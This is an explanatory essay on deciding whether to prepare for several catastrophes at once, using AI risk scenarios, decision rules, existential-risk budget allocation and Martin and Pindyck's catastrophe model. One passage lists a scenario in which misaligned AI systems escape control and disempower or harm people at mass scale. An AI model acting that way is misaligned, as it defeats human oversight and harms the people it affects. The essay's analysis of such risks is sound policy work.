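# Preparing for several bad AI outcomes at once

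## The argument for preparing for more than one bad outcome

Planning for advanced AI means planning for events that have not happened and that informed people disagree about. Governments, AI companies and researchers have listed what could go wrong. An attacker might use an AI system to help build a biological weapon, or a government might use AI to make itself impossible to remove. AI systems might escape the control of the people who run them. Millions of people might lose their jobs faster than the economy can create new ones. Few of the people making these lists claim to know which of these outcomes will happen, but they have to decide now where to direct money, staff and political effort.

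A common answer is that prudence requires preparing for every outcome that is serious enough. For two outcomes, A and B, the argument runs like this:

1. A and B are both plausible.
2. Either one would do great harm.
3. Nobody can say with confidence which of them will come.
4. Preparing for an outcome in advance reduces the harm it does.
5. Therefore a prudent planner prepares for both.

This is common sense in much of life. People insure their homes against fire and theft without first working out which is more likely. But the premises leave out how likely A and B are, how much harm preparation prevents, what resources it takes, and whether preparing for A makes B worse.

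The sure-thing principle in decision theory, the formal study of choice, seems to support the argument but rarely applies to preparing for two dangers. The statistician Leonard Savage, who named the principle, illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a certain property whether the Democrats or the Republicans won the next election. Savage reasoned that he should buy it without waiting for the result. But a planner who knew which of two dangers was coming would usually put everything into preparing for that one, so splitting the effort would not be the best choice in either case. Splitting becomes attractive only because the planner doesn't know which danger is coming, and how attractive it is depends on the quantities that the premises leave out.

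### Barak's families and Nolan's hurricane

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, asks readers to imagine that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly within the next decade or so, and then to work out how. Barak is a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, and he wrote the essay in his own name in July 2026. He sorts the bad scenarios into five families, which can overlap:

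- **Catastrophic misuse.** People use AI to cause a national or global disaster, through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Misalignment and loss of control.** AI systems that do not share their makers' aims disempower people or harm them on a mass scale.
- **Concentration of power among a few humans.** Extreme inequality hands a small class most of the political power, or bad actors use AI to turn a democracy authoritarian.
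- **A geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism.** AI upsets the balance between states, and authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- **"Hot mess."** Many lesser failures add up to a disaster that has no single cause.

If things do go badly, Barak's guess is that the hot mess will be the reason. (He also thinks that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.)

Barak accepts something close to the first three premises but does not draw the simple conclusion, because steps against one family can worsen another. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted firms, for example, may keep them from terrorists but also concentrates power. A step like this, which reduces one danger and increases another, is a conflicting measure. Barak therefore looks for directions that help in most cases, which are shared measures because they reduce two or more of the dangers at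 once. His first candidate is technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and controllable. This research directly addresses loss of control. It is also necessary for using AI to oversee governments, and by reducing accidents it would limit the volatility that contributes to a hot mess. He adds stronger cyber and biological defences, laws that stop officials from using AI for surveillance or power grabs, better AI tools for the bodies that oversee government, and widely shared economic gains.

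Hamilton Nolan argues in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* (2026) that the country would lose little by preparing for an AI catastrophe that never arrives, but far more by dismissing a danger that turns out to be real. Nolan, a labour journalist who distrusts the AI industry, says he does not know whether AI will transform the economy or turn out to be a bubble. He thinks its effect on work and wealth over the next decade could be anything from minor to larger than every other factor combined. He calls the preparation "disaster planning" and compares it to a city taking precautions against a hurricane that may miss it.

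Suppose preparation costs a country C whether or not a disaster happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of disaster is p, preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If precautions cost 1 and prevent a loss of 100, the probability only has to exceed 1%. If they cost 30, it has to exceed 30%. Nolan's reasoning is therefore stronger for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

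People disagree about how much these precautions would cost. Nolan proposes unions for far more workers, a stronger safety net, a wealth tax and an independent agency to vet AI models before release, and he notes that the list is more or less existing progressive economic policy. Readers who already want those policies lose nothing if the disaster never comes, but those who think a wealth tax does damage will set C much higher and may conclude from the same premises that the precautions aren't worth taking. Nolan also compares preparing only with not preparing. When two dangers compete for the same money, preparing for one means giving up some protection against the other, and that loss belongs in C. His hurricane analogy doesn't cover this case.

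### Four ways two dangers can be related

Whether two bad outcomes can both happen, and whether one can cause the other, matters as much as how bad they are. Researchers who study natural disasters have had to work this out for floods, storms and earthquakes. *Current methods of assessing multiple hazard risks* (Tilloy, 2022) lists five relations between hazards. In two of them, one hazard either triggers another or changes the conditions that govern it. These two can be treated as one here, leaving four relations, because in both cases the first hazard makes the second more likely.

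Take a danger A with a probability of 10% and a danger B with a probability of 20%.

If A and B are **independent**, A's arrival doesn't change the probability of B. Anticipation Hub's *Multi-hazard risk analysis methodologies* describes any overlap between such hazards as pure coincidence. The probability that both occur is 10% × 20% = 2%, and the probability that at least one occurs is 28%. Fully independent AI dangers are probably rare, since most AI dangers depend on how fast AI advances.

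If the two outcomes are **mutually exclusive**, the chance of both is zero and the chance of at least one rises to 30%. For example, AI cannot spread slowly, as electricity did, over the same years in which an uncontrollable superintelligence appears. Some of the preparation will certainly go unused, but the same reserve of money or trained staff can support both plans because only one of the emergencies can happen.

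**One bad outcome can make another more likely**, as when an earthquake loosens a hillside and raises the risk of a landslide. Suppose A has a 10% chance of happening and B has a 20% chance overall, but B's chance rises to 60% if A happens. The chance of both is then 6%, three times what it would be if they were independent. Preventing A would also lower the chance of B to about 16%. Barak's sketch of a "hot mess" is a chain of this kind. Job losses turn the public against AI, the building of data centres slows, and computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. A terrorist attack using AI then frightens the US government into restricting new models, China responds with a secret programme, and the race ends with one side tempted to strike first.

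**Both arise from one cause.** A single storm brings extreme wind and extreme rain. A sudden jump in AI capability could put people out of work and arm attackers in the same year. The probability of both may again be 6%, so records of past events could look exactly like those of a chain. Unlike in a chain, though, preventing A leaves B at 20%, so a planner who wants to reduce both has to act on the cause.

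Tilloy can measure such relations from weather data by dividing how often wind and rain occur together by how often they would if they were independent. In the invented example, that ratio is three. There are no decades of data on AI catastrophes, so planners have to argue for a relation from mechanisms. Barak's chain describes such mechanisms without any frequency data.

### Three rules and one table

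The calculation is simplest when A and B are mutually exclusive. Suppose exactly one of them will happen, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. A planner can do nothing, prepare for A only, prepare for B only, or split the effort between them. A real planner could divide a budget in any proportion, but one split is enough to show the problem. Losses are in arbitrary units, and preparation adds no loss.

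| Option | Loss if A comes | Loss if B comes | Worst loss | Maximum regret | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Prepare for A only | 20 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 − 80p |
| Prepare for B only | 100 | 30 | 100 | 80 | 30 + 70p |
| Split | 45 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 − 5p |

To follow the rule of *minimising the worst loss*, the planner finds the largest number in each row and picks the row where that number is smallest. The largest possible loss is 100 for three of the options and 50 for the split, so the planner picks the split.

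Under *minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, a planner chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the planner's loss and the smallest loss any option would have given in the same outcome. If A comes, the smallest loss is 20 and splitting the effort loses 45, a regret of 25. If B comes, the smallest loss is 30 and splitting loses 50, a regret of 20. The greatest regret from splitting is therefore 25, compared with 70 from preparing only for A (if B comes) and 80 from preparing only for B (if A comes), so the planner again splits the effort.

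*Expected harm* is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. If A and B are equally likely, the split has an expected harm of 47.5, compared with 60 for preparing only for A and 65 for preparing only for B. If A has probability p, the expected harm is 50 − 5p for the split, 100 − 80p for preparing only for A, and 30 + 70p for preparing only for B. The split therefore has the lowest expected harm only when p is between 4/15 and 2/3, or about 27% and 67%. When p is 80%, preparing only for A has an expected harm of 36, compared with 46 for the split. When p is 10%, preparing only for B has an expected harm of 37, compared with 49.5 for the split.

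All of this assumes that half an effort is worth having, but some half efforts may protect little, such as flood walls built to half the necessary height on two rivers. Suppose the split is less effective and now loses 70 if A comes and 75 if B comes. Its worst loss (75) and its greatest regret (50) are still the smallest in the table, but it no longer has the lowest expected harm at any probability. For that, p would have to be both above 60%, to beat preparing for B only, and below 33%, to beat preparing for A only. If the split is weaker still and loses 95 either way, the two rules that ignore probability also give different answers. Minimising the worst loss still favours the split, because 95 is less than 100, while minimax regret now favours preparing for A only, whose greatest regret is 70 against the split's 75.

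The right choice changed between versions, even though A and B were bad and the planner was ignorant in all of them. Whether to prepare for both therefore depends on the probabilities, what preparation achieves, and the decision rule, as well as on both outcomes being bad.

### The trouble with ignoring probability

The two rules that clearly favored the split ignore how likely each outcome is. This is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, but it is also the main objection to those rules. If A had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, a planner following either rule would still choose the split, accepting a loss of 50 in the almost certain event of B when another option would have lost only 30.

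Adding another outcome to the table makes the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, remark that governments have to prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasion. If added to the table, an invasion would cause 1,000 units of harm under any of the four existing options. A fifth option, space defence, would cut that to 900 but do nothing about A or B. Space defence would then have both the smallest worst loss and the smallest maximum regret, which is 80 against 100 for every other option. The two rules that recommended a sensible compromise would now recommend space defence instead. Under expected harm, an invasion with a one-in-a-million chance changes the comparison by a ten-thousandth of a unit. A rule that ignores probability can direct resources to any imaginable outcome, provided that somebody describes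 it as bad enough.

Premise 1 was supposed to prevent this by admitting only plausible outcomes, but "plausible" is a weak filter. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that someone could write hundreds of stories in which the world's whales dwindle to exactly eight, all purple. The number of stories doesn't show how likely the outcome is. An effective filter has to estimate likelihood, at least roughly, which brings probability back into the argument at the first premise.

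Critics often call this problem Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal bliss justifies belief in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* names two flaws in the original argument. Rival religions make the same promise on contradictory terms, and people reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities. The rival religions correspond exactly to the extra columns. Expected harm is also vulnerable to the wager if a planner treats one loss as infinite, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that some people treat human extinction in nearly that way. But a small probability alone does not make an argument a Pascal's wager. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that efforts to reduce a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred are not Pascalian, and suggests that something like one in ten billion might be, which leaves a lot of room for dispute about the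 probabilities in between.

The reply to the objection is that some fields have no usable probabilities, a condition analysts call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the models that describe a system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) credits a similar definition to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003). Of these unknowns, the probabilities matter most for the choice between A and B. On this view, a planner who writes down 40% and optimises has made up the number that decides the result, and RAND warns that such policies are brittle when events surprise their makers. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that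 advice based on predictions can undermine trust under these conditions.

AI arguably fits that description. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups did not converge, which is more telling than the figures themselves, now four years old. Track records cannot settle which group to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by their scores.

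In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the essay's main assumptions proved wrong. They call some of these "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. That name is slightly too strong, because an early warning system may help in every future and still leave regret in the table's sense, since the same money might have done more elsewhere. But these policies do avoid the alien problem, because the case for them doesn't depend on a single terrible future.

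Deep uncertainty also weakens the rival rules, though people who appeal to it mention this less often. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it does need the loss from each option in each scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as in size. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours planning across several scenarios over a single forecast, concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners then have to judge which scenarios are likelier.

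That judgement can often be coarse. In the original table, the planner only needed to know whether p lay between 27% and 67%. Advisers who estimate p at 30% and 60% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the split has the lowest expected harm at both figures and everywhere between. Estimates of 0.4% and 4% differ by a factor of ten but lead to the same decision, which is to prepare for B alone. The disagreement matters only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of a boundary, such as 5% and 40%. The planner then has to judge which adviser has the better reasons, whatever decision rule they use.

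## Two irreversible catastrophes and one budget

So far A and B have each carried a fixed loss that a country could survive. Other catastrophes would allow no recovery. Human extinction is the clearest example, and an irreversible collapse of civilisation is another. The philosopher Toby Ord counts both as existential catastrophes in *The Precipice* (2020) because they would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

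If A and B are both of this kind, the planner's aim is to get through without either. When the two are independent, the chance of doing so is

(1 − pA) × (1 − pB)

where pA and pB are the probabilities of A and B. If pA is 10% and pB is 5%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and the chance that at least one happens is 14.5%. Adding the two probabilities would give 15%. The extra half a point is the chance that both happen, which addition counts twice although the future can end only once.

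### How one danger changes the value of preventing another

Suppose a project could eliminate a 10% risk of catastrophe. If there is a second, independent risk of 10%, the project raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of 9 points. If the second risk is 90%, the project raises that chance from 9% to 10%, a gain of 1 point, because the second catastrophe would usually happen even when the project prevented the first.

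When a planner assesses one danger, the others that remain are its background risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) counts ignoring background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing an existential risk. Background risk can also lie in the future. If every century carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, people who survive this one can expect to survive four more centuries on average. If the chance is 0.1%, they can expect to survive nearly a thousand more. The length of the future greatly affects how much to spend on surviving this century, but not how to divide the money between A and B, because a longer future multiplies the benefit of avoiding either one by the same factor.

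Because of the interaction between A and B, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival more than the same cut to the smaller risk. Cutting pA by one point adds (1 − pB) of a point to the chance of survival, while cutting pB by one point adds (1 − pA) of a point. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme example, with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% chance by 5 points, to 9%, makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the 40% chance by 40 points, to 80%, makes it only 3.2%.

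If both catastrophes are very likely, that can also justify working on both, even without uncertainty about which will come. If A and B are independent and each has a 90% probability, the chance of survival is 1%. Removing A alone raises it by 9 percentage points, and then removing B raises it by another 90. Dealing with one therefore adds little to the chance of survival unless somebody also deals with the other.

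All this matters much less when the dangers are small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga calculated that if the chances of surviving two dangers are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the 90% is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the 99%. If the lower chance is 80%, the improvement is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero, and added that Ord notes this too, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and, as *Critical review of The Precipice* reports, attributed about ten percentage points of that to unaligned AI. If the AI danger is independent of the rest, removing it would raise the chance of survival by 9.3 points, close to the 10 a planner would get by simply adding up the reductions.

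Correlation between the dangers can matter more. If A has a 10% chance of happening, B has a 5% chance, and the two are independent, removing B raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. If B would happen only in futures where A happens too, removing B gains nothing, because A would still cause a catastrophe in those futures. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a programme called the Red Team Challenge, credits Ord with the point that high correlation makes the likelier dangers contribute a disproportionate share of the total risk.

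### Dividing two units of effort

Few projects remove a danger entirely. Suppose instead that x units of effort multiply a danger by e^(−x), so each unit cuts it to about 37% of its previous level. The probability of A then falls from 10% to 3.7% with the first unit and to 1.4% with the second. Effort has diminishing returns, since the first unit removes 6.3 percentage points and the second only 2.3.

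The planner has 2 units of effort to divide. The chance of survival is (1 − pA)(1 − pB), so raising (1 − pA) by 1% raises the chance of survival by 1%, whatever pB is. If the last bit of effort on A raised the chance of survival by a larger proportion than the last bit on B, moving some effort from B to A would improve the result. The best division therefore makes these proportional gains equal, unless one danger still offers the larger gain after receiving all the effort. In that case, the planner should keep all the effort there.

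In this example, a small amount of effort dx on A raises the chance of survival by the proportion pA/(1 − pA) × dx, where pA is the remaining risk from A. The same formula holds for B, so effort on either one helps equally when their remaining risks are equal. The planner should therefore work on A alone until its risk has halved to 5%, the same as B's. This takes ln 2 (about 0.69) units of effort, since e^(−0.69) is about one half. The other 1.31 units should be split evenly, which gives A about 1.35 in total and B about 0.65.

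| Units on A | Units on B | Risk left from A | Risk left from B | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.45% |
| 1.35 | 0.65 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

In this case, covering both dangers is the right choice, and a planner who split the budget evenly without any calculation would lose only about a third of a point.

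If the budget is less than 0.69 units, though, all of it should go to A. Spending half a unit on A leaves a total risk of 10.8%, while splitting it evenly leaves 11.4%. The conclusion of the simple argument for preparing for both is therefore false here, even though all four of its premises are true.

The 0.69 threshold depends on tractability, which is how well each danger responds to effort. If B responded twice as fast, so that x units multiplied its probability by e^(−2x), it would be worth funding with any budget above about 0.05 units. A planner therefore needs to know tractability as well as the probabilities to decide whether to fund B.

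It depends on severity too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* points out that comparing existential risks by probability assumes they are equally severe. Suppose B would destroy only half the value of the future. It then counts as a 2.5% danger of losing everything, and A should get 1.69 of the 2 units. If A is the one that would destroy half and B would destroy everything, both count as 5% dangers and the even split is exactly right. (Catastrophes that reduce consumption for a while and leave the future standing need a different model.)

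Sometimes the planner can also fund a shared measure. *A critique of The Precipice* suggests spending first on resilience, meaning the food, water, medicine and shelter that would keep at least a small population alive after any disaster. If a unit of such a measure were half as strong against each danger as a unit of specialised work, 2 units would match the even split and leave 5.45%. If it were three-quarters as strong, 2 units would leave 3.3%, well below the best result from specialised work. To beat specialised work, a shared measure therefore only has to be slightly more than half as strong against each danger. Stored food might well be that strong against two different pandemics, but this is harder to imagine against a hostile AI system.

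### When returns do not diminish

*What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?* gives two good reasons to expect diminishing returns. People who choose their projects well will fund the most efficient ones first, and reductions must eventually get smaller because no probability can fall below zero. But some work doesn't follow this pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish from a back garden, where each load costs about the same.

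With constant returns and small dangers, the planner should usually concentrate on one danger. If a unit of effort removes either two points from A or one point from B, every unit should go to A until A is gone, which takes 5 units. A doesn't get harder to reduce along the way, so switching to B earlier is never better.

Large dangers are different, because the survival chances multiply. Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for this case, assuming constant returns and a budget too small to remove any danger completely. For each danger, they divide the present chance of survival by the amount the whole budget would add to it, and the danger with the lower result gets more money. Suppose the whole budget would raise one survival chance from 4% to 9% or the other from 40% to 80%. The results are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1.0. With two dangers, the share for the one with the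 lower result is one half plus half the difference between the results. The first danger therefore gets 60% of the budget and the second gets 40%. The overall chance of survival is then 7% × 56%, or 3.9%, which is higher than if all the money went to either danger. If the two catastrophes instead did separate damage that could be added up, all the money should go to the second danger, where it adds the most percentage points.

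Splitting the budget can be disastrous when effort has a threshold. Suppose effort against A or B achieves nothing until it reaches 1.5 units, and after that works as before. With 2 units, the even split and the previously best division of 1.35 and 0.65 both leave the full 14.5% risk, the same as doing nothing. Putting everything into A leaves 6.3%. With 3 units the planner can reach both thresholds, and putting 1.5 into each leaves 3.3%, against 5.5% if all 3 go to A. A planner who can't yet reach either threshold might do better to wait. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* summarises a master's thesis about a philanthropist who spends over time. In its deliberately simple model, the best policy while funds are low is to spend nothing and let the money earn interest.

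These results assume that the planner knows where the threshold is. An engineer may know how high a flood wall has to be, but a researcher rarely knows how much work will solve an open problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a problem as having a fixed difficulty that nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. Work achieves nothing until it reaches that level, at which point the problem is completely solved. Judged in advance, the chance of success rises smoothly with the amount of work planned, because each extra unit might be the one that solves the problem.

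His approximation spreads the possible difficulties evenly on a logarithmic scale. If finding the answer could cost anything from $1 million to $100 million, spending $10 million gives a 50% chance of success, and spending another $90 million raises it to 100%. Each doubling within that range adds about 15 percentage points. A planner this uncertain faces diminishing returns instead of a sharp threshold, so splitting the budget is reasonable again. Splitting is still unreasonable if it leaves a problem with less than its lowest plausible cost, because that spending has no chance of success.

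Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this model to compare extra work on two existential risks. The value of a little more work on a risk is the probability of facing it multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. That chance is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work anyone will do on the problem before the answer is needed. If the problems look equally hard, the best division makes the work on each risk proportional to its probability (pA or pB), so A should get two-thirds of the budget.

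Ord recommends the same rule in *The Precipice*, where he calls it the Principle of Proportionality, for risks that are equally tractable or whose tractability nobody can compare. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt without arguing for it. It adds that the rule seems to come from another essay, in which Cotton-Barratt only guesses that people who know the benefits of solving several problems, but not their difficulty, should work on them all in proportion to the benefits. The 1/x model supplies an argument for the rule, but only if returns take that form. With 2 units, A gets 1.33 under proportionality and 1.35 under the earlier curve, but the near match is a coincidence. With 20 units, A gets 13.3 under proportionality and 10.35 under the curve. With half a unit, B still gets a third of the money under proportionality but nothing under the curve.

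The critics also question treating existential risks as equally tractable. They argue that scientists understand biological risks fairly well and that the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and policy, while researchers don't even have a precise account of how AI would go wrong. This counts against using proportionality without at least trying to estimate tractability, but it doesn't show which risk deserves more money, since AI might still be the much more likely danger.

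Untrained people tend to split money too evenly. Elga and colleagues asked volunteers in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The volunteers saw each disaster's probability and how far the full budget would reduce it. On a scale of spread from 0 (all the money to one project) to 1.10 (a third to each), the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the volunteers' 1.03. The volunteers correctly gave more to disasters that money could do more about, but they didn't give enough to the ones they were least likely to survive. Describing the projects as raising the chance of survival didn't help, and neither did showing how many times the full budget would multiply that chance.

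The volunteers were not policymakers, returns were constant, and many of the invented disasters were far more likely than any Ord describes. Still, the result gives some reason to be suspicious when preparing for everything feels obviously prudent. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with the total risk it would leave, so they don't have to compare projects one at a time.

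### Specialists in a diversified field

The best division applies to the total that everyone spends. Ord concludes that a single person or organisation should try to move that total closer to the ideal, and doesn't need to divide their own budget in the same proportions.

Suppose the 2 units come from 1,000 people who each contribute 0.002. The first 999 have put 1.2 units into A and almost 0.8 into B, which is slightly too little for A. A little more work on A then raises the chance of survival by about 35% more than the same work on B. Roughly 70 people would have to switch from B to A before that advantage disappeared, so one person's whole career is too small to remove it. The last person should therefore work only on A, because any time spent on B would do less good.

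Skill can reverse this. A virologist who would be twice as productive on B should work on B, because doubling outweighs a 35% advantage. Once the field's effort is divided in nearly the best way, an extra person does about as much good on either danger, so people can choose by ability and interest. Specialising also helps when a subject takes years to learn. Someone who needs five years to become useful in a subject and spends half their time on each of two may wait ten years to be useful in either.

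The field ends up covering both dangers even though hardly anyone in it works on both. But this works only if people know roughly what others are doing. If several hundred newcomers notice the same shortage and all move to A, A will have too many people and B too few.

A government or a very large foundation can't reason like the newcomer, because its own spending changes where the next unit would help most. If a funder controls 1 of the 2 units, and the other funders have together put half a unit into each danger, it should give its first 0.69 units to A and split the rest between A and B. In total, A gets about 0.85 units and B gets about 0.15.

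## Martin and Pindyck's model of several catastrophes

Most disasters leave people alive but poorer. After a severe pandemic or a nuclear attack on one city, the economy carries on from a lower level, and another disaster can strike the survivors. A government can also raise taxes if a danger justifies it, so its budget isn't fixed in advance. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) asked in *Averting Catastrophes* which of these dangers a society should pay to remove. They found that leaving a catastrophe alone can be best even when averting it, considered by itself, would be worth more than it costs.

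Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest fraction of its consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it. They express the cost in the same units, as a permanent tax on consumption just large enough to pay for the work. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends averting a catastrophe whenever willingness to pay exceeds the tax.

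Willingness to pay depends on risk aversion, written η (eta), which describes how much more a unit of consumption matters to people who have less. If consumption halves, an extra unit becomes 2^η times as valuable, which is twice as valuable when η is 1, four times when η is 2 and sixteen times when η is 4. Researchers in finance and macroeconomics usually put η between 2 and 5.

### Two catastrophes at 35% each

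Martin and Pindyck begin with two catastrophes that will certainly strike at a future date unless somebody averts them. Each would halve consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Consumption today is 1 and η is 2, which makes welfare in each period equal to −1 divided by consumption. Welfare is therefore always negative, and a number closer to zero is better. If society does nothing, welfare is −1 today and −4 in the future, a total of −5.

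Suppose first that there were only one catastrophe. Doing nothing would give utility of −1 today and −2 later, for a total of −3. Paying a fraction w of consumption to avert it would leave consumption of 1 − w in both periods, for a total utility of −2/(1 − w). This equals −3 when w is one third, so society would pay up to 33%.

When both catastrophes threaten, averting one of them for a fraction w gives −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. The other catastrophe is a background risk that raises willingness to pay, because people who expect to be poor have more to fear from a further loss. Averting both is worth 60%, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding 40% and 40%.

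Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%.

| Policy | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is better still. While both threaten, removing one is worth 40% and costs 35%. Once it is gone, removing the other is worth only 33% of what people have left. Society should avert both if the cost of averting each is below 33%, and neither if it is above 40%.

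The reason is easiest to see without the taxes. Averting one catastrophe raises future welfare from −4 to −2, a gain of 2. Averting the other then raises it from −2 to −1, a gain of only 1, but still requires a 35% sacrifice today. The argument for preparing for both fails here even though its premises could hardly be stronger, since both catastrophes are certain and either would halve consumption.

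### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes of several types strike at random, independently of one another and possibly more than once. Each strike permanently lowers consumption by a random fraction, and consumption otherwise grows at a steady rate. For each type, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay (w) and the tax (τ) into a benefit B and a cost K:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

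K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is 2, these become w/(1 − w) and τ/(1 − τ). A willingness to pay of 50% then gives a B of 1, and a tax of 20% gives a K of 0.25. To compare sets of projects, the planner adds up the Bs in each set, multiplies together the (1 + K) terms, and calculates

V = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K) terms).

Doing nothing gives a V of 1, and the best set is the one with the largest V. When η is 2, a V of 1.3 is as good as a permanent 30% rise in consumption. Benefits add because removing one type of catastrophe takes one term out of a sum of expected losses. Costs multiply because each tax applies to what the other taxes have left. (The two-period example follows the addition rule only roughly, since both catastrophes there strike once and at the same moment.)

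Suppose society is certainly going to avert catastrophe 1. It should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, B₂/K₂ would only have to exceed 1. Suppose η is 3, society would pay 60% to avert catastrophe 1 and 20% to avert catastrophe 2, and averting catastrophe 2 costs 10%. B₁ is then 5.25 and B₂/K₂ is about 2.4, far below the required 6.25. Society should not avert catastrophe 2, even though doing so would be worth twice its cost if it were the only project.

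Averting catastrophe 1 raises the bar because it gives society a better future. The cost of averting it doesn't appear in this test, so the bar would be just as high if that work were free. This depends on the assumption that taxes multiply. If they added up instead, averting several catastrophes would cost more and the case against averting them all would be stronger.

The effect also depends on η being above 1. A background catastrophe leaves less consumption for the next one to destroy, but makes each unit destroyed matter more. At η = 1 the two influences cancel out, and the ordinary rule gives the right answer for every project.

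### When the most valuable project is the one to drop

Martin and Pindyck show that starting with the best project and adding others for as long as they help can fail to select the best set. In their example, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, one large and two small. Society would pay up to 50% to avert the large one, and averting it costs 33%. It would pay up to 37.5% to avert either of the small ones, and averting each costs 20%.

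| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small | 1.41 |

A planner who can afford only one project should choose the large one. Adding a small project then raises V to 1.39, but adding the second small one lowers it, so a planner who adds projects one at a time would stop at the large project and one small one. Averting only the two small catastrophes is better. Averting both has a benefit of 1.2, compared with 1 for the large one, and costs only slightly more. Once society has averted both, a further project needs a ratio of B to K above 2.2, and the large one has a ratio of 2.

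In general the planner has to calculate V for every possible set, 128 of them with seven catastrophes, because no simple rule replaces the step-by-step method. But a few shortcuts hold. Society should never avert a catastrophe when the cost equals or exceeds the willingness to pay. If one worthwhile project has both the highest benefit and the lowest cost, it belongs in the best set. If risk aversion is high enough, the best set contains only one catastrophe.

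Many small projects can make further projects as hard to justify as one large project can. Suppose society faces a long list of identical small catastrophes. It would pay up to 2% to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 1.5%. It should avert about 17 of them if η is 2, but only 6 if η is 4.

### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck illustrated their model by applying it to seven dangers. They assumed that consumption grows by 2% a year and that people discount future welfare at 2% a year.

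| Catastrophe | Events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay (η = 2) | Willingness to pay (η = 4) | In the best set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Both values of η |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Both values of η |
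| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only η = 2 |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Both values of η |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | Neither |

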